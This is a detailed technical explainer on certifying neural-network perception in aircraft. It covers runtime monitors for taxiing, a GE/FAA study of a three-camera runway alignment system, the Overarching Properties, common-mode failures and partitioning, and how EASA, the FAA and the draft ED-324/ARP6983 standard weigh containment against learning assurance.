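Tightening a monitor's limits usually reduces missed hazards but makes it reject more good outputs. If a monitor checks the network ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly rejects one good output in a million, it will hand over control needlessly about once every 28 hours. If the network produces one hazardous output every 1,000 hours, there will be about 36 needless handovers for every necessary one.

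On a taxiway, each needless handover might delay the aircraft by a few minutes. In flight, the handover itself can be dangerous. If the backup function mishandles 1 handover in 100,000, this design would have a backup failure about once every 2.7 million hours, nearly always after a needless handover. Those failures would be more frequent than the undetected hazards from a monitor that misses 1 in 10,000. Requiring two or three rejections in a row before a handover would prevent many needless handovers but delay every necessary one.

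That delay leaves the backup function less room to recover. In the taxiing example, the aircraft drifts sideways at half a metre a second, so it moves one metre during a two-second delay. That metre would use up the entire allowance for an error in the monitor's position estimate.

A sharper steering error could take the aircraft past the 8-metre limit even if the monitor triggered the backup function at once. Suppose the network turns the aircraft so that it moves 20 centimetres sideways for every metre forward. Braking from 10 metres a second takes 50 metres, so even an aircraft that started on the centreline would end up 10 metres to the side. To prevent this, the designers have to limit how sharply the network may steer at that speed, make the aircraft taxi more slowly, or provide a backup function that steers as well as brakes.

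## A neural network for steering on the runway at the highest assurance level

In the taxiing demonstration, the monitor could order a halt when the network failed. But an aircraft that has just touched down is moving too fast to stop at once, so losing its steering can be as dangerous as steering the wrong way. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that uses neural networks to keep the aircraft on the runway's centreline after touchdown until it stops.

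The team works at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. The FAA sponsored the research and published it in July 2026, with a notice that it is not FAA policy. The team assumed assurance level A to give a hard test to a method it had first tried on a level D battery monitor. One possible use is to land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

### Three cameras and a very small network

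The design has a camera on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds its own perception unit, which contains an input filter and a neural network. The filter blocks images that are too unlike the training data. The network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A flight management system, the computer that normally handles navigation, compares the three sets of estimates and decides on a correction, which the autopilot carries out.

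Software in each camera unit first shrinks the picture, using a method from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). It crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to 128 by 256 grey pixels, and divides them into 128 square boxes. For each box, it averages only the 16 brightest of the 256 pixels. A painted line covering a sixteenth of a box therefore appears at full brightness, but so does a streak of glare of the same size. Finally, the software shifts all the values so they average 0.5, which helps the network work in different lighting.

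The network has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons, followed by two outputs. If the first layer holds the 128 pixel values and each layer connects fully to the next, the network has only 2,290 trainable parameters.

Katz, Corso and colleagues had already published the images in *NASA ULI Aircraft Taxi Dataset* (2021). The GE team compared five networks, four trained on one kind of lighting each and one trained on all four kinds, and chose the last for its design. The losses in the table combine the squared errors in position and heading, so lower is better.

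| Lighting | Training images | Test images | Loss when trained on all lighting | Loss when trained on this lighting only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 | 15.7 | 21.6 |
| Total | 179,327 | 26,396 | | |

The chosen network's loss is four to six times higher at night than in the other conditions. Because the loss squares the errors, typical errors are a little more than twice as large. Adding more night images might not help much, since night already has the most training images and the network trained only on them did even worse.

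The combined loss doesn't show how many metres the network is out. It therefore can't be compared with Boeing's 1.5-metre limit for TaxiNet.

All the images show one simulated runway, at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. They provide no evidence about other runways or the other two cameras. If the wing cameras are 7 metres from the middle of the aircraft, the network has learned to allow for a camera 7 metres to the right. Given the left camera's images, it would place the aircraft 14 metres too far to the left. Each camera position needs its own training images, or at least its own correction. Julian and colleagues left the use of a camera on the other wing to future work, and the GE study doesn't describe how to train networks for the other two cameras.

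### The Overarching Properties

At Level A, DO-178C's tracing and coverage objectives would either prevent this network's approval or prove little about it. The GE team instead used the Overarching Properties, which came out of a 2015 FAA workshop. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains that if a product has three properties that together are sufficient for safety, an authority can approve it without prescribing how the developer shows them.

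- **Intent:** The recorded requirements correctly and completely capture what the stakeholders need, including what the regulations and the safety assessment demand.
- **Correctness:** The product does what those requirements specify, in all known normal and abnormal operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** Any part of the product that the requirements don't call for has no unacceptable impact, meaning that it doesn't compromise the safety assessment.

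Checking the runway study's example requirements against the first property, intent, exposes a problem. They require the perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway, but not the distance from the centreline, and they set no accuracy for either. A network could meet these requirements and still place the aircraft on the grass. The team wrote them to illustrate its method, but a real applicant would need a much fuller set to show intent.

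Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) argues that they are too abstract to serve as a complete means of compliance until someone refines them. The group that developed the properties tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has them. After case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in that approach, the group turned to structured arguments, in which a developer states a claim, the premises that support it and the evidence for each premise.

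Daw and Holloway reply in *From Skepticism to Understanding* that the properties are deliberately abstract so that they can fit new technologies. They point to a series of case studies, including GE's battery monitor, whose developers could not fully show intent or correctness because they could not establish that their data represented real operation. This case supports the claim that the method can reveal gaps in the evidence. It also shows how hard the method is to complete, even for a Level D component with a few inputs from a battery.

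### Why innocuity is hard for a network

In conventional software, engineers can usually find the parts that no requirement calls for. For example, if a developer reuses a navigation library that also calculates fuel use, and no requirement of the new product traces to that function, the developer can remove it, disable it or show that it is harmless.

None of the runway network's 2,290 numbers traces to a requirement. Any of them might help the network find the centreline in most images but cause errors in a few. Cofer (2023) therefore asks how to show that training has introduced no unintended behaviour.

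The GE team's argument avoids having to identify the parts. It has two premises:

1. A safety assessment of the network and its filter identifies every failure condition, meaning any behaviour that could contribute to an unacceptable impact on the larger system.
2. Requirements mitigate each of those failure conditions.

If both premises hold, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact, whichever part it might be.

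The logic works, but the first premise is very demanding. Paul and colleagues concede that, for non-deterministic systems in the real world, it is hard to prove mathematically that engineers have identified all the failure conditions. They reduce the difficulty by defining a failure condition broadly, as any network behaviour that can lead to a failure at a higher level, whatever its cause. Engineers then don't have to predict every puddle or worn marking that might cause a wrong estimate. However, the argument then depends much more on the second premise, because the mitigation has to handle wrong estimates that nobody has predicted.

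As one mitigation, the team requires the training data to include every known, non-adversarial variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. Earlier work by Julian and colleagues shows why this can't be enough. Their network used the same image processing, and in 400 ordinary simulated runs the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. They then used a verification tool to search for small image changes that would mislead the network. Changing each pixel by at most 3.5% of the brightness range could steer the aircraft more than 10 metres off the centreline, while random changes of the same size never moved it beyond 5 metres. The network was easiest to mislead as the aircraft crossed the gaps between the centreline's dashes. The changes were artificial, but the gaps are an ordinary runway feature, and the ordinary runs had not exposed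 the weakness.

### Moving part of the mitigation downstream

In the battery study, *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023), the team required the network component's own requirements to mitigate every failure. The team called its innocuity argument an "ad-hoc solution" to the problem of identifying a network's parts.

That version did not work for the runway system because a network can produce a wrong output for an ordinary image that it has not seen before. The filter lets the image through because nothing about it is unusual, and the network has no other information for detecting the error. Under the 2026 argument, requirements on the downstream component, here the flight management system, can therefore provide the mitigation.

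The arrangement depends on what the team calls hybrid certification. Developers use the Overarching Properties for each network and its filter. They can use DO-178C and the matching hardware and systems standards for the flight management system and other conventional parts. The innocuity argument needs a downstream requirement adequate to contain the failure, and the DO-178C evidence shows that the flight management system meets it. This division of work is sensible because a rule for comparing three numbers is easy to trace, code and test at Level A.

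Hybrid certification also puts the image-shrinking software outside the network component, so its developers verify it separately. They must ensure the images get exactly the same treatment in training, qualification tests and flight. If an update made the software average the 20 brightest pixels instead of the 16 brightest, thin lines would look dimmer and the earlier test results might no longer apply, even though the network had not changed.

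### Ten cycles of disagreement

The study gives one downstream requirement. The flight management system must announce a failure to determine the aircraft's position when "all three lateral correction inputs disagree for 10 consecutive cycles". The team does not specify how long a cycle lasts or how fast the aircraft is moving, and both matter:

distance before the announcement = speed × 10 ÷ cycles per second

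The next table assumes that the aircraft points 2 degrees away from the runway's direction throughout the ten cycles. The sideways drift is the distance travelled multiplied by the sine of that angle, as in the motion model of *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). The table uses one cycle a second, the rate at which the simulator recorded the images, and 5 metres a second, the taxiing speed in Julian and colleagues' tests. The other values are assumptions.

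| Speed (m/s) | Cycles per second | Time (s) | Distance (m) | Sideways drift (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 1 | 10 | 300 | 10.5 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 600 | 20.9 |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 60 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.5 | 30 | 1.0 |

At one cycle a second, the requirement is useless for an aircraft that has just landed. The system would need at least 14 cycles a second to keep the drift within Boeing's 1.5-metre limit when the aircraft is moving at 60 metres a second. The pilot would still have to respond to the announcement, and a two-second reaction would let the aircraft drift another 4.2 metres.

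Requiring the disagreements to be consecutive creates another weakness. If the networks disagree for nine cycles, agree for one and then disagree for nine more, each agreement restarts the count and the announcement may never come. A rule that required ten disagreements in the last twelve cycles would catch this pattern.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, and the flight management system treats two estimates as agreeing if they are within a metre of each other and steers by the majority. The study specifies neither a tolerance nor a voting rule. In the table, "all three disagree" means that no two estimates agree.

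| Right camera's estimate (m) | Nose camera's estimate (m) | Left camera's estimate (m) | Failure announced after ten cycles? | Position used for steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | No | About 0 m, which is right |
| 5.0 | −3.0 | 0.1 | Yes | No majority |
| 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.1 | No | About 5 m, which is wrong |
| 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.9 | No | About 5 m, which is wrong |

The requirement works when only one network makes a mistake, because the other two outvote it. When two or three networks make the same mistake, the system accepts the wrong position and steers the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline without any announcement. A stricter reading, under which a single dissenting estimate counts as disagreement, would catch a mistake shared by two networks but not one shared by all three. No rule that only compares the three estimates can catch a mistake they all share, however fast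 the cycles are.

As with the two sign-reading networks, the important question is how often the errors have a common cause. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that TaxiNet mistook another runway marking for the centreline. This is a plausible common cause, because all three of the GE design's cameras could see such a marking. The paper also traced some failures to the camera's position on one side of the aircraft, and three cameras in different places should help with those.

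*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) found that TaxiNet steered more safely at night than in the morning, because the misleading marking was too dark for it to detect. The GE study's network, however, has larger average errors at night. The two results don't conflict, since the average error over thousands of images can be low even when one well-lit marking causes a network to steer the aircraft off the runway.

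Holloway's definition of a safety assessment includes the evaluation of common modes, which are single causes that make several components fail at once. Paul and colleagues list misleading data from the combined set of cameras and networks as a catastrophic failure condition. But their downstream requirement covers only disagreement between the networks, so it doesn't mitigate that failure when the networks agree. The second premise of the innocuity argument is therefore false under the published requirements.

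An independent source of position could fill the gap. A radio guidance signal, for example, would not depend on runway markings and could take over after an announced failure. The study describes the flight management system as combining the camera estimates with other sensor information, but sets no requirement for this. The team rates the loss of steering as catastrophic in itself, so announcing a failure is not enough unless a pilot or another system can steer. In the version with no human override, nobody could act on the announcement.

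### What the team leaves open

The team describes the three cameras as a simple, notional way to illustrate downstream mitigation. It lists its failure conditions as examples and doesn't supply the evidence the premises need. The study therefore provides a structure for a safety argument that an applicant would still have to complete. So far, the structure covers only networks trained on labelled examples before flight.

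Several open questions concern basic parts of the design. The team asks how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build the input filter. This is especially difficult because the camera unit reduces the image to 128 numbers before the filter receives it, which removes much of the detail that might reveal a problem. The team also asks how to test whether a dataset represents complex operating conditions, and how to give a network a failure probability like the ones engineers use for sensors. Without such a probability, an applicant can't show by calculation that the system meets the target of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

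Another open question is how to detect a network's failures reliably while it is running. He and Schumann are studying this in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, for a network with nearly the same task, guiding an uncrewed aircraft along the runway's centreline.

### The partitioning the design would need

The GE study does not describe any partitioning between the networks and the flight management system, or specify whether they share a computer. By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) combines the Overarching Properties with partitioned software and a run-time assurance switch.

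The omission affects the innocuity argument. The study lists two failure conditions for the network: a wrong estimate from a distorted image, and a missing estimate after the filter rejects an unfamiliar image. Neither covers a network program that overwrites the flight management system's memory or uses its processor time. The argument has to address such interference because it could compromise the safety assessment. But the second premise accepts only requirements on the network component or the downstream component, and these cannot reliably prevent the interference. An applicant would therefore have to extend the premise to include requirements on the separation kernel.

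DO-178C requires partitioning only when components on a shared computer have different software levels, and here every component is nominally Level A. However, the networks' Level A status would be justified by the Overarching Properties, and the flight management system's by DO-178C's 71 objectives. Without partitioning, software that had not met those objectives could alter software that had, so an authority would have good reason to require partitioning anyway.

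The nominal levels create a similar problem for the data. Section 6.3.3 of DO-178C calls for protection against erroneous inputs from a component with a lower software level. If the networks count as Level A, that provision doesn't apply to their estimates, even though those estimates are the least certain data in the system. The downstream requirement then has to provide all the protection.

On a shared computer, the design would need a Level A kernel and Level A configuration tables. Each network would need its own partition, with a permitted channel to the flight management system but none to the autopilot. Someone other than the developer would have to confirm the partitioning's integrity. If the computer had several active cores, the multicore guidance would apply. A single hardware failure could stop all three networks if they shared a processor, so at least some of them should run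 on separate computers.

The network's small size would make partitioning fairly easy. At four bytes each, its 2,290 numbers take up about nine kilobytes, so they should fit in a processor's cache and cause little memory traffic. A network that could handle many real runways would probably need to be much larger.

Partitioning also affects whether the ten-cycle check works. Suppose all three networks run in one partition and send their estimates through sampling ports. If the partition stops while the aircraft is on the centreline, the flight management system keeps reading three old estimates that agree with each other, so it never starts counting, even as the aircraft drifts off the centreline. If each network had its own partition and only one stopped, its old estimate would soon differ from the other two, which could outvote it. The flight management system would still need to check the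 age of the images, in case every network stopped at once.

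## How regulators propose to treat architecture around machine learning

The GE runway study is research, not policy, so an applicant with a real product needs other guidance. As of late 2026, EASA has published proposed specifications and a series of concept papers, an industry committee has a draft standard, and the FAA has a roadmap and an agreement with one manufacturer. The applicant needs to know how much evidence about a network each organization still expects when partitions and a monitor already surround it.

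A hypothetical landing aid on an airliner uses a neural network to estimate, from nose-camera images, how far the aircraft is to the side of its approach path, and displays the estimate to the pilots. A conventional monitor compares each estimate with the aircraft's satellite position and blanks the display if the two differ by more than 15 metres. The network's training ended before flight, and it runs in its own partition on a computer that also runs Level A flight control software. The pilots have other instruments, so the safety assessment rates misleading guidance as a major failure condition, which makes the aid Level C.

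### Containment or learning assurance

Some engineers want to certify neural networks with the methods they already use. "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance," Ford of Collins Aerospace says in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. Ford would verify each feature by its behaviour and effect on safety. In this view, pilots don't care whether a feature uses a neural network, as long as it works and alerts them when it fails.

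For the landing aid, this approach would put much of the effort into the monitor, which engineers could verify under DO-178C. The run-time assurance designs that ASTM F3269 covers do the same.

EASA's alternative is learning assurance. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) quotes EASA's definition, which requires developers to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished network must also perform as required, cope with disturbances and work on inputs it has not seen before. EASA (2026) justified this approach in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, arguing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

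Suppose snow hides the runway's edges and the network places the aircraft 30 metres too far to the left. The monitor blanks the display, which prevents harm but leaves the pilots without guidance when they may need it. If the error is 12 metres, the monitor leaves the display on. A monitor can block some wrong outputs, but only better data or training can make the network more accurate.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, takes a stricter position. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that "black box" systems are unsuitable for use on board if nobody can understand or track how they reach their outputs. Taken literally, this would rule out most neural networks, no matter how good the monitor was.

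EASA accepts checking as a substitute for evidence in one case, for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. Such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An airborne monitor can seldom check that thoroughly. The landing aid's monitor, for example, can determine the aircraft's position only to within several metres, and the network would be unnecessary if the monitor could determine it exactly.

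### EASA's proposed specifications and concept papers

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft set of specifications on AI trustworthiness, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). The draft does not yet bind applicants, and a second proposal will apply its general specifications to particular areas of aviation.

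The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA told Halldale that the amount of evidence it requires would depend on how much authority a system has and how much it affects safety. The part of the framework closest to containment is "safety risk mitigation"; the framework also covers robustness, explainability and human oversight. EASA would limit the criticality of AI systems at first and forbid safety-related ones from continuing to learn in service. Operators would have to measure performance and detect deviations after approval.

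EASA's concept papers contain the more detailed guidance. EASA published Issue 02 in March 2024 and can apply its objectives to individual projects, though it describes the document as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge) and advanced automation (in which the person responsible may be remote or absent).

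The concept papers classify systems by AI level, which is separate from software level. AI Level 1 assists people, Level 2 shares tasks with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. The landing aid is AI Level 1 because it only shows an estimate. If it also steered the aircraft under the pilots' supervision, it would probably be AI Level 2, even if its software level stayed the same.

Pilots are part of the landing aid's containment because they can ignore the display and use other instruments. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The applicant would have to show that the pilots get a clear alert when the display goes blank, know what to do next, and have time to do it.

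Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, report that EASA does not allow a machine-learning component a lower assurance level simply because it is part of a larger system. The component needs the full evidence for its assigned level. EASA will initially refuse components that include Level A or B items. Where nobody can fully explain a network's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures to deal with the remaining risk. A monitor could be one of these measures, so EASA's framework requires both containment and learning assurance.

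The next table shows how the main objectives that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe apply to the landing aid. The codes come from the concept papers, where DM stands for data management and LM for learning management.

| Objective | What EASA expects | Possible evidence for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Complete, accurate and correctly labelled data | Images from all the intended runways, weather and light, each checked against the aircraft's surveyed position |
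| LM-02, LM-05 | Performance measures, tested on independent data | An average error below 3 metres on approaches kept out of training |
| LM-03 | A record of the training environment, and qualification if the applicant relies on it | A list of the training software and computers |
| LM-04 | "Quantifiable generalization bounds" | A numerical limit on how much worse the network could perform on new approaches than on the recorded ones |
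| LM-06 | No loss of performance when the network moves to the aircraft | A comparison of the original network with the version on the flight computer |

The data objectives could be the most expensive to meet. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that there are no safety gaps in the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. One method EASA suggests is to divide those conditions into boxes and check the data in each.

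Suppose the applicant divides distance, height and sideways offset into ten ranges each, visibility into five, time of day into four and runway markings into five types. That makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 100,000 boxes. At 30 images per box, the applicant needs three million images. The dataset in the GE runway study has about 206,000, or about two per box, and they all show one runway. Dividing rainfall into five ranges as well would raise the number needed to 15 million.

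Architecture could reduce this burden. If one of the four times of day is night, a conventional function that turns the landing aid off at night would leave the applicant with 25,000 fewer boxes to cover. The function would need to be reliable, but checking the time and the aircraft's position is much easier than showing that a network works in the dark. This kind of containment earns credit by restricting the conditions in which the network operates, so the conventional function doesn't have to detect wrong outputs.

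### The draft industry standard

EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for aeronautical systems that use machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) expects authorities to recognise it as a means of compliance, as they do DO-178C. The committee had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its EUROCAE web page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples should follow by mid-2027.

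The first edition covers networks trained on labelled examples before flight, up to Level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft. It excludes information security and human factors. The committee had received about 1,800 comments in a first ballot by the time of that presentation, so details may have changed.

The draft groups one or more trained models with the data processing they need to run, and treats the group as a single unit for assurance, called the machine-learning constituent. In the landing aid, the constituent would contain the network and the software that crops and shrinks the camera images. The GE study, by contrast, left its image-shrinking software outside the network component.

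By this definition, the monitor falls outside the constituent because the network can run without it. The monitor, the display software and the separation kernel would therefore need the usual DO-178C evidence. The kernel would still have to be Level A because it also protects flight control.

Engineers first write the constituent's requirements, collect and check data, train the network and verify that the trained network meets the requirements. They then implement it in software under DO-178C, in hardware under DO-254, or in both.

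Evidence about the data and training would support the trained network's weights, while DO-178C would cover the code that uses them. This division could help with the tracing problem that makes Level C difficult, because a programmer can trace each loop in the code to a layer of the network.

An error can arise between the two stages even if each succeeds on its own. Suppose engineers store the weights as 8-bit numbers to make the network faster, and the rounding moves some estimates by 4 metres. DO-178C tests can confirm that the code does the 8-bit arithmetic correctly without detecting that the estimates are worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore stress that engineers must compare the implemented network with the trained one after integrating it into the system or software.

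Even a network that passes this comparison will sometimes be wrong. The committee's presentation treats safety in machine learning as performance above agreed thresholds, with some errors accepted. If the landing aid's requirements allow errors of more than 15 metres in 1 of every 1,000 images, a network that stays within that rate counts as correct under the standard. The rest of the aircraft has to tolerate the errors the requirements allow. The draft leaves this to the existing system safety process, largely unchanged.

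### Whether the Level C limit counts the architecture

The draft's limit matters most for functions more critical than the landing aid. According to the presentation, the standard cannot be used if a functional hazard assessment gives an outcome above item level C. That assessment rates the failures of whole functions, but engineers normally assign item levels later, after accounting for monitors and other independent components. The wording therefore does not make clear whether the limit applies to the function or to the network inside it.

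Suppose wrong steering by a runway network could be catastrophic, and the designers surround the network with a Level A monitor and backup function. Fenn and colleagues worked out from ARP4754A that the network itself then has to be at least Level C. The designers can use the new standard if its limit applies to the network, but not if it applies to the steering function, even with the monitor in place.

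EASA's wording favours the first reading because it excludes machine-learning constituents that include Level A or B items. If the Level A monitor used the same image-preparation software as the network, that software would have to be Level A. Because the software is part of the machine-learning constituent, EASA would then exclude the whole constituent. Designers could avoid this by giving the monitor its own sensor data.

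### The FAA's roadmap and its agreement with Collins

The first principle of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is to use current safety requirements, processes and methods for AI "except where they are found to be inadequate". The FAA plans to begin with lower-risk uses and systems that don't learn in flight, and to develop its methods as it gains experience.

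The FAA's approach leaves more room for containment than EASA's, since the existing methods already include monitors, partitions and safety assessments. But the FAA doesn't accept these as a replacement for evidence about the network. Under the roadmap, an AI developer is responsible for the system's performance and has to provide assurance that it is acceptable. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning adds that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

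Collins tested the FAA's approach with a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. A compact neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function only gives advice, so it is Level D. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results to the FAA. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper, the FAA's usual way of settling a question that existing guidance doesn't cover. Collins still has to supply the evidence of compliance for each product.

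According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer of Collins, being only part of the software did not reduce the assurance the network needed. The function was about as well contained as an advisory function can be, since a pilot decided whether to follow each recommendation. That helped justify Level D, but the FAA still wanted to see the data and the training process.

The FAA has criticised the draft industry standard for focusing on how developers build a network and giving too little attention to the network installed on the aircraft. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics that applicants should turn into requirements and support with evidence. The examples in the table are illustrative.

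| Characteristic | Possible evidence for the landing aid |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the estimates match the surveyed positions in the data |
| Behaviour | What the network reports both in its intended conditions and outside them, such as over a snow-covered runway |
| Expected error | A statistical estimate of the error on approaches the network has not seen |
| Level of confidence | 95% confidence that the average error is below 3 metres |
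| Sensitivity | How far the estimate moves if the image becomes slightly brighter |
| Data completeness | Data for every distance, height, offset and lighting condition in which the aid may operate |

None of the six items on the list measures the monitor. The list overlaps heavily with EASA's objectives, especially on accuracy and data coverage, so an applicant could use many of the same tests for both authorities. EASA would also examine how the developer chose the data and trained the network, while the FAA would focus on measurements of the finished product.

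The landing aid would need its own discussion with the FAA. In its *Q1 2026 Transport Airplane Issues List* (2026), the FAA tells applicants who plan to use machine learning to coordinate with its avionics software specialists, and warns these applicants that they may need an issue paper. It also asks applicants to notify the agency if they want to use Level C flight management software for hazardous operations, such as some satellite-guided approaches. FAA engineers would therefore probably question whether misleading landing guidance is only a major failure condition.

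The list also refers to an FAA position paper on when flight-critical systems should use dissimilarity and how to reduce common causes of failure. The entry doesn't mention machine learning. An applicant could use the paper to help argue that the network and the satellite-based monitor fail for different reasons, but would still need the evidence about the network.

### How much evidence a monitor could save

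Containment can still make the evidence easier to obtain. The target for a major failure condition is about one occurrence per 100,000 flight hours. If the aircraft makes one approach every two flight hours, this target allows misleading guidance to reach the pilots on no more than 1 approach in 50,000.

To show with 95% confidence that an undetected dangerous error occurs on at most 1 approach in 50,000, an applicant testing the network alone would need about 150,000 independent test approaches without a dangerous error. If a monitor misses only 1 dangerous error in 50, the network may make such an error once in 1,000 approaches, and 3,000 test approaches without a dangerous error are enough. But the applicant must also test the monitor on about 150 independent dangerous errors, and it must detect them all.

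| Dangerous errors the monitor misses | Errors the network may make | Error-free approaches needed | Errors needed to test the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no monitor) | 1 in 50,000 approaches | 150,000 | None |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5,000 approaches | 15,000 | 30 |
| 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 approaches | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 approaches | 300 | 1,500 |

A good monitor greatly reduces testing, but the system in the last row would make a poor product because the display would go blank from a network error on about 1 approach in 100, and pilots might stop trusting it. The calculation also needs an error rate for the network, which has to come from representative data. Even the strongest argument for containment therefore depends on some evidence from learning assurance.

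Both authorities refuse to give a component relief for being part of a larger system, but that doesn't clearly forbid this calculation. A monitor with a measured detection rate is a better reason for credit than the presence of other software. The applicant would still have to meet EASA's data objectives or the FAA's data completeness requirement, because 3,000 approaches to the same few runways in clear weather would be weak evidence.

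Lowering the network's level could save more work. Under the simplified ARP4754A rules for a major failure condition, the monitor could keep Level C while the network's level matched its own effects. If losing the landing guidance were only a minor failure, the network would be Level D, as for the Collins function, and the problems with tracing and coverage would largely disappear. An authority might still insist on Level C evidence for a network whose wrong answers can have major effects, so the applicant would need to settle the point before starting development. To claim Level D, the applicant would also have to show that the network and the monitor are independent.
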